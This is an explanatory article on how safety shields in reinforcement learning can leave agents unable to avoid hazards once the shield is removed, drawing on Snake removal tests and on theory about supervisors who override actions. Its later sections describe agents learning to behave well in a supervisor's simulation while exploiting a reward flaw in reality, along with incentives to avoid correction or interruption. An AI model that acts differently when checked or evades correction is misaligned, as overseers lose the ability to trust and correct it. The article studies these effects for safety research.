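# Skill degradation under safety shielding: how correcting a learning agent's errors can leave it unable to avoid them

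## What a shield does and what it hides from the learner

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. Some errors are too harmful to allow, so engineers often add a mechanism that stops dangerous actions before they take effect. Computer scientists call this mechanism a shield, and roboticists usually call it a safety filter. A shield can prevent accidents during training, and in many tasks it also speeds up learning. But it can cause skill degradation, meaning that the program lacks a skill it would otherwise have acquired. A program that has never experienced the result of a bad action may keep proposing that action, with disastrous results once the shield is missing or wrong and no longer blocks it.

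### Learning by trial and error

At each step, the learning program, or agent, observes the state of its environment (such as a drone's position and speed, or the layout of a game board), picks an action, and receives a number called the reward together with the next state. Its policy, π(a|s), gives the probability of picking action a in state s. Training aims to find a policy that maximizes long-run total reward. This total, called the return, is r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

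Immediate reward is a poor guide on its own, because a step that looks harmless may lead to a crash ten steps later. Most algorithms therefore keep a value estimate Q(s, a), a prediction of the return that will follow if the agent takes action a in state s. Q-learning, one of the older algorithms, revises the estimate after every step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here s′ is the next state, the maximum is over the actions a′ available there, and α is a small step size. The term in brackets is the difference between what the agent predicted and what it now has reason to expect, and the update moves the estimate by a fraction α of that difference. In larger problems, a neural network called the critic produces the estimates.

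The rule uses whatever reward arrived, whether or not the agent's own choice caused it, and it changes only the entry for the recorded state and action. Both facts matter once a shield is in place.

An agent that always took the action with the highest current estimate would never discover that another was better. So it has to explore by trying actions whose results it cannot yet predict. In a common scheme, the agent takes the action with the highest estimate most of the time and a random one otherwise.

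Exploration makes learning dangerous. Shperberg, Liu and Stone (2022), in *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects*, give the example of a self-driving car. We can tolerate clumsy acceleration or odd lane positions while the car improves, but we cannot let it learn about rear-end collisions by having them. They also point out that the fatal action may come long before the failure. In their illustration, a chain of states leads to disaster whatever the agent does, so the real mistake was the action that led into the chain. Punishing the agent for crashes does not solve the problem, because it learns from the punishment only after a crash. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) note in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that even an agent that has stopped exploring may still pick an unsafe action.

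### Blocking and correcting

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the standard account of shielding. Its shield is built from a safety specification in temporal logic (a formal language for stating what must always or never happen) and a coarse model of how the environment can behave. An algorithm uses these to work out in advance which actions are safe, treating the problem as a game against a hostile environment. It starts with the set of states that violate the specification, adds every state from which the environment can force the agent into the set, and repeats this until the set stops growing. The shield then permits an action only if the agent is certain to stay outside that set.

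Their water tank example shows why a shield must look ahead. The tank holds 100 litres and must never overflow. Up to 2 litres a second can flow in, and the valve must stay in a new position for at least three seconds. The shield therefore stops the agent from opening the valve above 93 litres, even though the tank still has room, because three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres and there is no guarantee that any water will leave in that time.

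A shield can act at either of two points. A blocking shield (Alshiekh and colleagues call it preemptive) acts before the choice and removes the unsafe actions from the agent's menu. Shperberg and colleagues write the result as a rescaled policy:

π_S(a|s) = π(a|s) · S(s, a) / Z

S(s, a) is 1 for a safe action and 0 for an unsafe one, and Z is the total probability the policy gives to safe actions. If the policy gives probability 0.5 to an unsafe action and 0.3 and 0.2 to two safe ones, the shielded agent takes the safe ones with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4.

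A correcting shield ("post-posed" in the 2017 paper) acts after the agent has chosen an action. It passes this proposed action on if it is safe and substitutes another if it is not. The action that reaches the environment is the executed action. The substitute can be a random safe action, the output of a simple fail-safe controller, or the safe action closest to the proposal. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) calls the last method action projection. Projection suits robots because their actions are continuous quantities, such as thrust or steering angle, for which "closest" has a natural meaning.

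Correction, unlike blocking, raises the question of how the agent should learn from a reward when it proposed one action and the environment received another. Alshiekh and colleagues update the executed action with that reward, which is uncontroversial, and offer two ways to treat the proposed action. The agent can assign it a punishment, and so learn that it was unsafe without ever carrying it out. Or the agent can credit it with the reward that the substitute earned. They acknowledge that under this second rule, unsafe actions may well become part of the agent's best policy, since proposing them leads to good outcomes. They add that the shield must stay on after training in both cases, because even punishment does not guarantee that the final policy never proposes unsafe actions.

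In another variant, the agent submits a ranked list of actions and the shield executes the first safe one, so one step can update several actions. In a 15 by 9 grid world with a moving opponent, only the agent that ranked three actions and was not punished for unsafe ones found the best route. Agents that submitted one action, or that were punished for unsafe actions, settled on a worse route. In other experiments, shielded agents learned a driving task and the water tank task faster than unshielded ones, and did about equally well at the Atari game *Seaquest*.

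These benefits are real, but all of them come from agents that kept their shields. The paper's convergence argument also assumes that the shield stays in place. A fixed shield and an environment together behave like a single environment, so an algorithm that converges in ordinary environments also converges in this one. It converges to a good policy for a world in which the shield replaces unsafe actions with safe ones.

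### Two lost signals

*Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin, 2026) describes a filter that keeps teams of robots from colliding during training. The filter hides the consequences of unsafe actions from the learner, and it also keeps near-collision states out of the training data. These are separate effects, and a small made-up example shows how each works.

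Suppose an agent is in a single state at the top of a cliff, with two actions. Taking a short path down returns 8, and jumping returns −100. An unshielded learner that tries both will soon learn estimates close to those numbers and take the path.

If a correcting shield turns every jump into a walk down the path, and the agent credits the reward to the action it proposed, it receives 8 whether it proposes the path or the jump. Both estimates settle at 8, so the agent has no reason to prefer either action. If it then chooses each half the time once the shield is gone, its average return is (8 − 100)/2 = −46.

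The agent has learned correctly here. With the shield in place, the jump is worth 8, and an agent that proposes it half the time does as well as any agent can. In richer tasks, a shield may map many different unsafe proposals to the same executed action, which researchers call action aliasing. The learner then has many equally valued proposals to choose among.

One remedy is a correction penalty, a small negative reward whenever the shield intervenes. With a penalty of 1, the jump is worth 7 and the path 8, so an agent that always takes the higher estimate walks down the path, with or without the shield. But the penalty restores only the order of the two actions. The agent learns a gap of 1 point when the true gap is 108, so an error of a little over one point in the critic would reverse the order. Many algorithms also keep some randomness in the final policy. For instance, an agent that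 picks actions with probability proportional to e^Q would practically never jump if it had learned the true values, but with estimates of 8 and 7 it would jump about 27 percent of the time, for an unshielded average of about −21.

Another remedy is partial shielding, in which the shield operates only some of the time. If it catches each jump with probability p, the jump's expected return is 8p − 100(1 − p), or 108p − 100. At p = 0.99 that is 6.92, which again puts the jump below the path, and this time the agent learns the difference from actual falls. The drawback is that it must fall, on average once every hundred jumps, and it also learns slowly. It has about a 60 percent chance of making its first fifty jumps without a fall, and until the first fall the jump looks exactly as good as the path. It takes roughly a hundred jumps for the typical error in their average return to shrink to the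 size of the 1.08-point gap between jump and path. Phasing the shield out during training, by lowering p as the agent improves, involves the same trade-off.

A blocking shield instead removes the jump from the agent's options, so the agent never receives a reward for it and its estimate of the jump's value never changes. If all the estimates start at 0, the agent will finish with 8 for the path and 0 for the jump, so it will behave safely without the shield, but only by luck. If they start at 20 (high starting values are a common way to encourage exploration), the jump will look like the best action once the shield is removed. The jump's estimate also stays at its starting value under a correcting shield if the agent records only executed actions. Könighofer and colleagues recommend tying the reward to the executed action, because correction otherwise disrupts the link between an action and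 its reward. This prevents the agent from wrongly crediting the jump with 8, but the agent still doesn't learn that the jump's reward is −100.

*A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) gives a numerical example of the missing update. Masking is the usual name for blocking in game-playing systems. The paper uses a policy gradient algorithm, which adjusts the scores behind the policy directly instead of estimating values first. With four equally likely actions and a reward of 1 for the first, the update is +0.75 for the first action's score and −0.25 for each of the others. When a mask removes the third action, the updates become +0.67, −0.33, 0 and −0.33, so training in that state does not change the masked action's score.

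In a neural network, though, a blocked action's score can still change, because the network uses the same parameters in every state and training in one state shifts scores in others. If jumping is a good way to cross a ditch, the network may also give it a high score at the cliff, where the shield has always blocked it. What the agent does without the shield then depends on how the network generalises. In *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026) tested whether such networks could distinguish states where a given action was valid from states where it was not, by comparing the network's internal activity in the two. Under masking, the correlation stayed at about 0.8 or higher throughout training. They suggest this is because the mask excludes invalid actions outside the network, so no training signal pushes the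 network to represent the difference. When they also trained the network to predict which actions were valid, the correlation fell to about 0.4.

### States the agent never visits

So far the agent has only had to choose at the top of the cliff. Now suppose the path runs close to the drop and the agent's steps wander a little. In training, the shield nudges it back before it gets near the edge. Without the shield, it reaches the edge on one walk in ten and has to make another choice there. It can step back, which rejoins the path and returns 8, or step forward, which returns −100.

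The edge is a near-failure state, meaning that failure soon follows unless the agent acts correctly. The agent has never been there, so its estimates for stepping back and stepping forward come only from initialisation or from training elsewhere, and its choice between them is arbitrary. If it chooses each equally often, it averages −46 at the edge and 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × (−46) = 2.6 over all its walks, compared with 8 for an agent that always steps back.

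This agent may have learned not to jump. A correction penalty at the top of the cliff teaches it nothing about the edge, since it never proposed an action there that the shield could penalise. Gadipudi and colleagues faced the same two problems with their robot teams. They trained the policy only on executed, safe actions, which removes the false credit, but judged this insufficient by itself because the data still lacked the near-collision states that an unfiltered policy may reach. An unshielded learner experiences such states through its own mistakes. Könighofer and colleagues, who advocate shielding, list the loss of this experience among its drawbacks, because visiting unsafe states can help an agent generalise and understand its task.

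How much the missing states matter depends on the task. The edge is irrelevant if nothing ever pushes the agent off the path, but wind, sensor noise, other vehicles and the agent's own small errors can all do so.

### Removal tests and what counts as degradation

In a removal test, researchers switch the shield off after training to see what the agent can do alone. If the agent does well with its shield and markedly worse without it, it relies on the shield. Showing skill degradation requires a further comparison, in which the agent does worse in the removal test than a comparable agent that trained without a shield. The two agents should have trained on the same task, with the same algorithm and the same amount of experience.

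Huang and Ontañón's results on masking show why mask-trained agents need to be compared with agents trained without a mask. They trained agents to gather resources in a small strategy game, with a mask that hid units the agent could not select or attack. With the mask, agents scored 40 on maps of every size. When the mask was removed after training, they scored 33.5 on the smallest map and 25.9, 17.3 and 17.4 as the maps grew, and on the two largest they wasted most of their moves on invalid selections. These agents had clearly come to rely on the mask. Yet on the three larger maps they were still more skilled, even without it, than agents trained with a penalty for invalid moves instead of a mask, which never scored above 1. On the smallest map, agents trained without a mask did better than the mask-trained agents acting alone when the penalty was 0.01, scoring 40, but worse when there was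 no penalty, scoring 30.25. The mask in this game blocked only invalid moves, so a mistake wasted time but did no other harm.

Zabounidis and colleagues got the opposite result in *Craftax*, a game of exploration and crafting with 43 actions, where their masks blocked unsafe moves such as stepping into lava as well as impossible ones. After training with the mask, their strongest type of agent scored 45.6 with it and −0.9 without it. The same type scored 43.9 when trained without a mask. This is severe degradation by the definition above. The −0.9 calls for some care, because the paper lists it among results for masks that the agent predicts for itself, and these agents had not been trained to predict them. An agent with that training scored 43.2 using its own predicted masks.

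Training without a mask also caused problems, so an unshielded agent is sometimes a poor baseline for comparison. Unmasked agents learned in corridors that trying to descend a staircase achieves nothing, and because of shared parameters, they became less likely to try it on staircases too. The probability of descending where it was possible fell from about 0.023 to below 0.0001 within 50 million frames, and the agents spent much of their training recovering.

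Degradation in this sense is different from losing a skill. To show a loss, an experimenter would have to take an agent that already avoided the hazard, train it further behind a shield, and find it worse at avoiding the hazard than before. Such a loss is possible in the cliff example. If the jump's estimate starts at its true value of −100, with the correcting shield that credits proposals and a step size α of 0.1, each exploratory jump moves the estimate a tenth of the way towards 8, and after 45 jumps it is about 7. But the masking experiments began with untrained agents, so they show that the agents never acquired the skill.

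Separately, a cautious shield can lower reward while it is still on. In a package-delivery simulation by Könighofer and colleagues, a shield that tolerated no risk of collision sent a drone the long way round a building, for a lower final reward than shields that tolerated a 3 or 5 percent risk. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) addresses the broader worry that filters hold learning back. It proves that if the filter prevents every violation and otherwise restricts the agent as little as possible, training in the filtered environment converges to the best safe policy. This guarantee applies only while the filter stays on. In the cliff example, an agent can earn the maximum of 8 with its shield and −46 without it.

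Whether degradation matters depends on what happens to the shield after training. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, accept that an agent may come to depend on its filter and perform badly without it, but they see no problem as long as the filter also runs in use. A filter can't always do so. The filter of Gadipudi and colleagues needs the position and intended action of every robot in the team, and the number of constraints grows with the square of the team's size. The masks of Zabounidis and colleagues come from a simulator's exact knowledge of the game, which a physical robot would not have. A shield that stays on can still fail if its model of the world is wrong. If the model marks a dangerous state as harmless, the shield will let the agent enter it, and the agent will then have to get out of the kind of state that its training left out.

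## A Snake game in which shielded learners won less often on their own

In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) ran an early removal test on a shield meant to prevent accidents. They wanted to know whether an agent could train safely behind a shield and learn a policy that was safe without it. Two of them, Bettina Könighofer and Roderick Bloem, had helped write the 2017 paper that set out the standard account of shielding, so they had no obvious motive to look for a bad result.

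The experiments used a two-player version of *Snake*. Each player steers a snake through a maze of corridors and tries to eat all the apples of its own colour before the opponent does the same. A player can also win by cutting the other snake off so that it crashes. If the two heads collide, the game is a tie. The learning agent played against an already trained agent. The game suits the question because a snake has to take some risks to win.

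### How the shield rates a corridor

A snake can change course only at corners and crossings, so each choice commits it to a whole corridor. While it travels along one corridor, the shield works out the risk of every corridor it could enter next. It builds a small model of where both snakes might be when the learner reaches the crossing, then follows each possibility for a fixed number of further steps, h, called the horizon. The opponent's turns enter the model as probabilities. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, give a compact formula for this kind of risk:

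risk(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · m(s′, h − 1)

The sum runs over the possible next states s′, and P is the probability of reaching each one. The term m(s′, h − 1) is the lowest collision probability the agent can achieve from s′ over the remaining steps.

Suppose the opponent has a 30 percent chance of entering the left-hand corridor from its far end, which would make a crash unavoidable. If the corridor is otherwise safe, its risk is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3. The shield blocks every corridor whose risk exceeds a threshold λ, so it would block this one at a strict λ = 0.01 but not at a permissive λ = 0.5. If every corridor's risk exceeds λ, the shield leaves only the safest one open, so the snake always has a move.

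Because m is a minimum, the calculation assumes that the agent will make the safest choice at every later crossing. A shield that stays on comes close to enforcing this. An agent playing without the shield may choose badly at the next crossing, so a corridor can be more dangerous for it than the shield's rating indicates.

The shield is "online" because it does these calculations during play. Each calculation took less than a second for horizons of up to 17 steps, but the time grew exponentially with the horizon. The researchers chose a horizon of 15 steps. An earlier shield for a comparable game, which calculated all the risks in advance, needed about six hours for a horizon of 10.

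### Three agents and an informed shield

Agent 1 used a simple form of Q-learning, and its only input was the distance to the next apple. It earned 10 points for eating an apple and 50 for winning by eating them all, and lost 100 for losing. After training, the shielded agent won 96 games out of 100 and the unshielded one won 54. The 54 wins probably belong to an agent playing without a shield. The researchers describe these games as played "keeping the shield in place", which could mean that both agents had one, but *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of the work, gives the same percentages for "shielded" and "unshielded" play.

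That result measures how useful the shield is, but it provides very little evidence about what the agents learned. Agent 1 observes only its distance to the next apple, not the other snake's position, so neither version of it could have learned to avoid the other snake.

Agents 2 and 3 used deep Q-learning, in which a neural network estimates the values, and their networks received the map and the positions of both snakes and the apples. Agent 2's rewards favoured caution: 30 for an apple, 100 for winning by eating apples, nothing for cutting the opponent off, and −100 for a loss or a tie. It learned to keep its distance and collect apples. Agent 3 was more reckless. It earned only 10 for an apple but 100 for any win, with −100 for a loss and −50 for a tie. These rewards encouraged it to cut the opponent off, which requires getting close.

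The researchers trained each of these agents in four ways: without a shield, with an ordinary blocking shield at λ = 0.01, and with what they call an informed shield at λ = 0.01 and at λ = 0.5. The informed shield adds a form of correction penalty to make up for the feedback that blocking removes. Whenever the snake reaches a crossing with blocked corridors, the agent receives −100 for each one, whether or not it would have chosen it. This penalty is as large as the one for losing a game, so if the agent failed to learn from it, the reason was not that the penalty was too small.

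Every agent trained for 270,000 steps. The researchers matched the agents on steps rather than games because unshielded snakes crash often early in training, which makes their games shorter. An equal number of games would have given the shielded agents more experience.

### What happened when the shield came off

During training, with the shields active, every shielded version of both agents earned more reward than the unshielded version. Every 10,000 steps, the researchers paused training and tested the current policy in 1,000 games without a shield. In these games, the version of Agent 2 that had trained without a shield earned clearly higher rewards and collided less often than the shielded versions. Agents trained with the ordinary shield or the permissive informed shield had failed to learn to avoid collisions, while the agent trained with the strict informed shield collided significantly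 less often than those two.

The difference was larger for Agent 3. At the end of training, each version played 1,000 games alone and 1,000 with a shield at λ = 0.01:

| How Agent 3 trained | Wins without a shield | Average reward without a shield | Wins with a shield | Average reward with a shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 78.13 | 913 | 95.97 |
| Ordinary shield, λ = 0.01 | 698 | 39.06 | 906 | 93.26 |
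| Informed shield, λ = 0.01 | 776 | 60.28 | 919 | 97.50 |
| Informed shield, λ = 0.5 | 741 | 45.05 | 925 | 96.89 |

With a shield, each of the four versions won between 906 and 925 games, a spread that luck could easily produce. These losses all came from the opponent finishing its apples first, never from a collision. So the four had learned the rest of the game about equally well.

They differed in how well they stayed alive without help. The version trained with an ordinary shield won 208 fewer games when the shield was removed, compared with 43 fewer for the version trained without one. The shielded learner had come to rely on the shield, and its skill had also degraded. On its own, it won 172 fewer games than the unshielded learner, which had the same rewards and number of training steps. It failed to win 302 games, compared with 130 for the unshielded learner.

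The agent with the 913 result received a shield only after training, but did about as well with it as the agents that had trained with one. By contrast, *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023) reports that agents shielded during training did better than agents shielded only afterwards, whose learned strategies could conflict with the shield.

Playing style may explain part of the gap, along with ignorance of danger. The three shielded versions of Agent 3 concentrated on cutting off the opponent instead of avoiding it and eating apples. This is a sensible way to win when a shield prevents the crashes that usually result, but without the shield it takes the snake into the most dangerous situations in the game. An agent could know the risks of each corridor fairly well and still do badly because its strategy relied on the shield. The win counts do not show how much of the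 gap comes from playing style.

### Why the penalties closed only part of the gap

The ordinary shield and the strict informed shield had the same threshold and differed only in the penalties, so comparing them shows the effect of the penalties most clearly. Penalties raised the number of unshielded wins from 698 to 776, which closed 45 percent of the gap to 870. The permissive informed shield closed 25 percent, but the researchers did not train an agent with an ordinary shield at λ = 0.5, so we can't tell how much of that came from its penalties and how much from its looser threshold.

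Könighofer and colleagues tentatively suggest that the shield's penalty comes too long before the possible collision. An unshielded snake that crashes receives its −100 penalty right after the move that caused the crash, when the obstacle is directly in front of it. An informed shield penalises the choice of a corridor at a crossing, when a collision is still several steps away and may never happen. The network has to connect this penalty with an arrangement of snakes and corridors that does not yet look like a collision, which may be harder to learn.

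This is plausible, but the distance between the choice and the crash can't be the whole problem. An unshielded agent also has to learn that some corridors lead to crashes several steps later. It can do so because Q-learning passes low values back from each state to the one before it, and the agent has been through all of those states. The informed agent has only the choice at the crossing and the penalty for it. If the researchers are right about the delay, it may matter mainly because the agent never experiences the near-failure states between the choice and the collision, and penalties don't provide that experience.

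The experiments do not test this suggestion, because the researchers varied the threshold rather than the delay. A direct test would hold the threshold fixed and vary the delay, for example by shortening the horizon so that the shield stepped in, and penalised the agent, only when a collision was close. If anything, the results are slight evidence against the suggestion. A corridor with a risk above 0.5 is more likely to be one where the collision is near and the opponent's path almost settled, so if delay were the problem, the agents should have learned better with the permissive informed shield. Both did worse with it. But the threshold also changes how many corridors the shield penalises and which situations the agent gets into, and for Agent 3 the difference between 776 and 741 wins is small enough that it might be due to luck.

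The flat penalty is another possible cause. In the example above, an agent that enters a corridor with a 30 percent chance of a crash loses about 30 points on average in penalties for losing the game. The strict informed shield gives that corridor a penalty of −100, the same as a corridor with a 2 percent or 90 percent risk. The permissive one gives it no penalty, so the agent has to learn about the risk by crashing. Neither gives the agent a graded measure of danger, which it needs to choose the least dangerous of several risky corridors. Some researchers instead scale the penalty to the size of the correction.

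Penalties may also carry over to states where they shouldn't apply, much as the lesson about staircases did in *Craftax*. Zabounidis and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, this effect makes a valid action exponentially less likely in states the agent has not yet visited. Their proof covers policy gradient training, not Q-learning, but a penalty for turning left at one crossing could also distort a *Snake* network's estimate for turning left at another, where left is the safe way out.

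The 2025 review by Könighofer and colleagues still lists negative rewards for risky actions as a way to encourage policies that are both effective and safe. The *Snake* results only partly support this. Strict penalties helped, but a shielded agent trained with them still did worse without the shield than an agent that had learned by crashing. The researchers concluded that an agent trained with a shield also needs one after training.

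### How much weight the result can bear

These results come from one game, and the removal tests cover two of its maps. The network was small, with three convolutional layers (which pick out local patterns in an image or grid) followed by two linear stages. Training lasted 270,000 steps, whereas the *Craftax* agents trained for tens of millions. A larger network might generalise better from the penalties, and longer training could narrow or widen the gap.

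A more serious problem is that the paper does not mention repeated training runs or random seeds (the numbers that fix a program's random choices), so each row of the table may describe a single trained network. A thousand games are enough to measure one network well, since luck in the games would rarely produce a difference of more than about 35 wins between two equally good agents, and the main gap is 172. But the games can't show how another network would have performed after the same training with different random choices.

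In deep reinforcement learning that variation can be large. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) describes ten training runs that differed only in their seeds. When the researchers split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group, the two learning curves differed by a statistically significant amount. In *CRAX* (2026), a set of simulated tasks for comparing safe learning methods, the margin of error on the final scores averaged about 90 percent of the mean with two runs, 40 percent with three and 22 percent with five. The *Snake* gap is about 20 percent of the unshielded agent's wins. The tasks are very different, so the comparison is rough, but it does mean that 172 is not a precise estimate. Huang and Ontañón, by comparison, averaged their masking results over four seeds.

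The direction of the effect is more believable than its size. Unshielded training did better than all three kinds of shielded training for two agents with different rewards and maps. The three comparisons for each agent are not fully independent, because they share the same unshielded run, and if that run was lucky, all three shielded versions would look bad. But for luck to explain the results, the unshielded runs of both agents would have to have been lucky.

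The group's later work has not settled the matter, because it reports no removal test. Pranger and Könighofer compare shielded with unshielded training in two small grid worlds and average their results over five runs. In one of these worlds, the agent must reach a goal without being caught by an adversary, and the unshielded agent never learned an effective way to avoid it. A removal test there might find no degradation, because the shielded agent would be compared with one that lacked the skill being tested. The *Snake* result depended on an unshielded agent that could learn from many crashes.

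## How the learning rule treats an action that was changed

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, proved that a Q-learning agent can train under a supervisor who overrides its actions and still learn the best policy for a world without the supervisor. The *Snake* agents, in a study published a year later, were also Q-learners, but they did badly without their shields. The two results are compatible because a strict shield violates a condition of the theorem. What the agent learns also depends on which action it records after a correction.

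### Learning under interruptions

The theorem comes from work on off-switches. In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong (2016) described a warehouse robot that gets more reward for carrying boxes in from outside than for sorting them indoors. When it rains, someone has to shut the robot down and carry it inside. If the robot treats these shutdowns as part of the task, it may learn to stay indoors and sort boxes. Orseau and Armstrong wanted an agent that learns as if nobody would ever interrupt it again.

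They modelled an interruption as a temporary change of policy. In state s, the interrupted agent takes action a with probability

θ · I(s) · π_INT(a|s) + (1 − θ · I(s)) · π(a|s)

Here I(s) is 1 in states that call for an interruption and 0 elsewhere, π_INT is the policy imposed on the agent, and θ is the probability that the interruption takes effect.

"Safely Interruptible Agents" (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) proves that interruptions, which override the agent's chosen action, don't stop Q-learning from learning the policy that is best without them, but that they can stop the similar algorithm Sarsa. Q-learning's update uses the value of the best next action, whereas Sarsa's uses the value of the action the agent actually takes next, which an interruption may have forced.

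Orseau and Armstrong's counterexample has two states and a discount factor of 0.5. The agent can stay in the first state for a reward of 0.9 per step, or move back and forth between the two for a reward of 1 per step. An interruption in the second state reduces the reward there to 0. Without interruptions, moving is worth 2 and staying is worth 1.8. If interruptions occur at least half the time, moving is worth less than 1.75, so Sarsa learns to stay. If the interruptions then stop, it still stays, although moving would be worth 0.2 more. They fixed this with a small change to the update, which now draws the next action from the agent's own policy even when an interruption has imposed a different one.

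### Proposals and behaviour

These interruptions depend on the state the agent is in, but a shield's corrections also depend on the action the agent proposes. Langlois and Everitt's model covers both cases. It starts from a Markov decision process, the standard formal description of a reinforcement learning problem, and adds a function P_A(a|π, s), the probability that the environment receives action a in state s when the agent's policy is π. They call the result a Modified-Action Markov Decision Process.

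Without a supervisor, P_A(a|π, s) is π(a|s). With a blocking shield, it is π with the probability of unsafe actions set to zero and the other probabilities rescaled. Because P_A takes the whole policy as input, it can also describe a supervisor who tests the agent in a simulator before deciding whether to let it act.

Langlois and Everitt call π, which describes what the agent proposes, the virtual policy, and P_A(a|π, s), which describes what actually happens, the empirical policy. At the top of the cliff, an agent might have a virtual policy of jumping half the time but an empirical policy of always walking down the path, because a shield corrects the jumps. Without the shield, the agent would follow its virtual policy and jump half the time.

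### Four objectives that come apart

In an ordinary decision process, the usual definitions of the best policy are equivalent. Langlois and Everitt showed that these definitions can lead to different policies once something modifies the agent's actions.

The most direct objective is to maximise total reward:

π = argmax E[ Σ γᵗ Rₜ | π ]

Evolution strategies work this way. They try many variations of a policy and favour those that score well. The scores include the effects of any corrections, so the highest-scoring policy is optimal when corrections are in place. It may perform terribly without them, as the agent at the cliff did.

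Q-learning instead looks for values that satisfy the Bellman optimality equation:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[ max Q(s′, a′) ]

The policy then picks the action with the highest value. P_A does not appear in the equation. The reward and next state are those that follow when the environment receives a, and the maximum covers every action a′, including those the supervisor would stop. This is the equation for the same process without a supervisor, so its solution gives the optimal policy without corrections.

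Sarsa replaces the maximum with an average over the agent's next action, and there are two ways to choose that action. Virtual Sarsa draws it from the agent's own policy:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[ Q(s′, a′) ], with a′ drawn from π

P_A does not appear here either. If the agent always picks the action with the highest value under these estimates, the policy improvement theorem guarantees that its policy is optimal for the world without corrections.

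Empirical Sarsa uses the same equation but draws a′ from P_A, so it averages over the actions that are executed. It estimates the value of executing a now, with later actions subject to correction. The agent therefore chooses its current action as if nobody could change it. The resulting policy need not be optimal either with or without corrections, and sometimes no stable policy exists. In one example, a supervisor replaces an action only if the agent is certain to choose it. No policy is stable because the action has the highest estimated value until the agent commits to it, and then the estimate drops.

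The choice between the two Sarsas could lead to reliance on a shield, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a route along the cliff is worth 8 and an inland route is worth 7. Because the agent still explores, it has a 2 percent chance on the cliff route of a random step over the edge, which carries a penalty of 100. Assume it already knows this penalty. Virtual Sarsa values the cliff route at 0.98 × 8 − 0.02 × 100 = 5.84, so the agent goes inland. Empirical Sarsa learns from a record in which the shield catches every slip, so it values the cliff route at 8 and the agent takes it. If the shield is removed and the random steps continue, that agent will average 5.84 instead of 7. Q-learning would also choose the cliff route, but it would do so even if it had trained without a shield, because its maximum assumes that the next step is never a slip. The issue doesn't arise in the convergence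 proofs for the two Sarsas, because they require exploration to fade away.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), which introduced a set of small test environments, explained the difference between Q-learning and Sarsa differently. According to the paper, overrides don't affect what Q-learning learns because it is off-policy, meaning that it can learn about one policy while following another. Virtual Sarsa is a counterexample, because it learns about the policy it is following and still reaches the same answer as Q-learning. The source of the next action in the update better predicts whether overrides will affect what an algorithm learns.

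Objectives that take corrections into account can also reward an agent for avoiding corrections. Langlois and Everitt identified these incentives with causal diagrams. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues later questioned the reliability of this method in *Discovering Agents* (2022). Their criticism does not affect the results about which policy is optimal, because those results follow from the equations.

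### A supervisor who checks a simulation

To test the theory, Langlois and Everitt built an environment in which the agent chooses between doing a task in reality and doing it in simulation. One time in ten, it gets the opposite of what it chose. Completing the task earns a reward of 2 in reality and 0 in simulation. Exploiting a flaw in the reward function earns 3 in reality and 1 in simulation. If the agent enters the real task, a supervisor first runs its policy in the simulation. If the simulated agent exploits the flaw, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent receives −3.

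They trained each algorithm 100 times for ten million steps, and every run of an algorithm produced the same policy. They did not report a removal test, but the payoffs make it easy to calculate what each policy would earn on average with and without the supervisor:

| Learning rule | Task chosen | Action in simulation | Action in reality | Average with supervisor | Average without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
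| Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa | Real | Exploit | Exploit | −2.6 | 2.8 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulated | Exploit | Exploit | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Evolution strategy | Real | Complete | Exploit | 2.7 | 2.7 |

As the theory predicts, Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa received the least reward during training but would receive the most possible without the supervisor. When the supervisor aborts the task, these agents attribute the −3 reward to the abort action, so exploiting keeps its value of 3. The evolution strategy found the best policy under supervision, which was to behave well in the simulation and exploit the flaw in reality.

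Without supervision, the Q-learner earns its 2.8 by doing what the supervisor was meant to prevent, so its good result is unsafe. Ignoring corrections preserves skill at earning the environment's reward, which helps if the reward already includes the harm, as with the −100 for a fall. But if only the shield enforces a rule, the agent has no reason to follow it on its own.

Ignoring modifications can also be a mistake when they are permanent. In a task adapted from *AI Safety Gridworlds*, the agent can drink whisky on the way to its goal. Drinking it earns a small reward, but afterwards random moves replace 90 percent of the agent's choices. Agents trained with Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa drank the whisky, while those trained with Empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy avoided it.

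### What the convergence theorem requires

The argument so far describes the solution to Q-learning's equation but does not show that an agent reaches it. Langlois and Everitt proved that Q-learning's estimates converge to the true values for the unsupervised world if the agent visits every state-action pair infinitely often. A visit counts only if the environment receives the action. They note that taking random actions some of the time, the usual way to meet this condition, does not guarantee it, because the supervisor can override those actions too.

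A shield that always stops the jump violates the coverage condition, and one that keeps the agent away from the edge prevents it from experiencing any state-action pair there. Both versions of Sarsa require the same coverage, so switching to Virtual Sarsa doesn't help.

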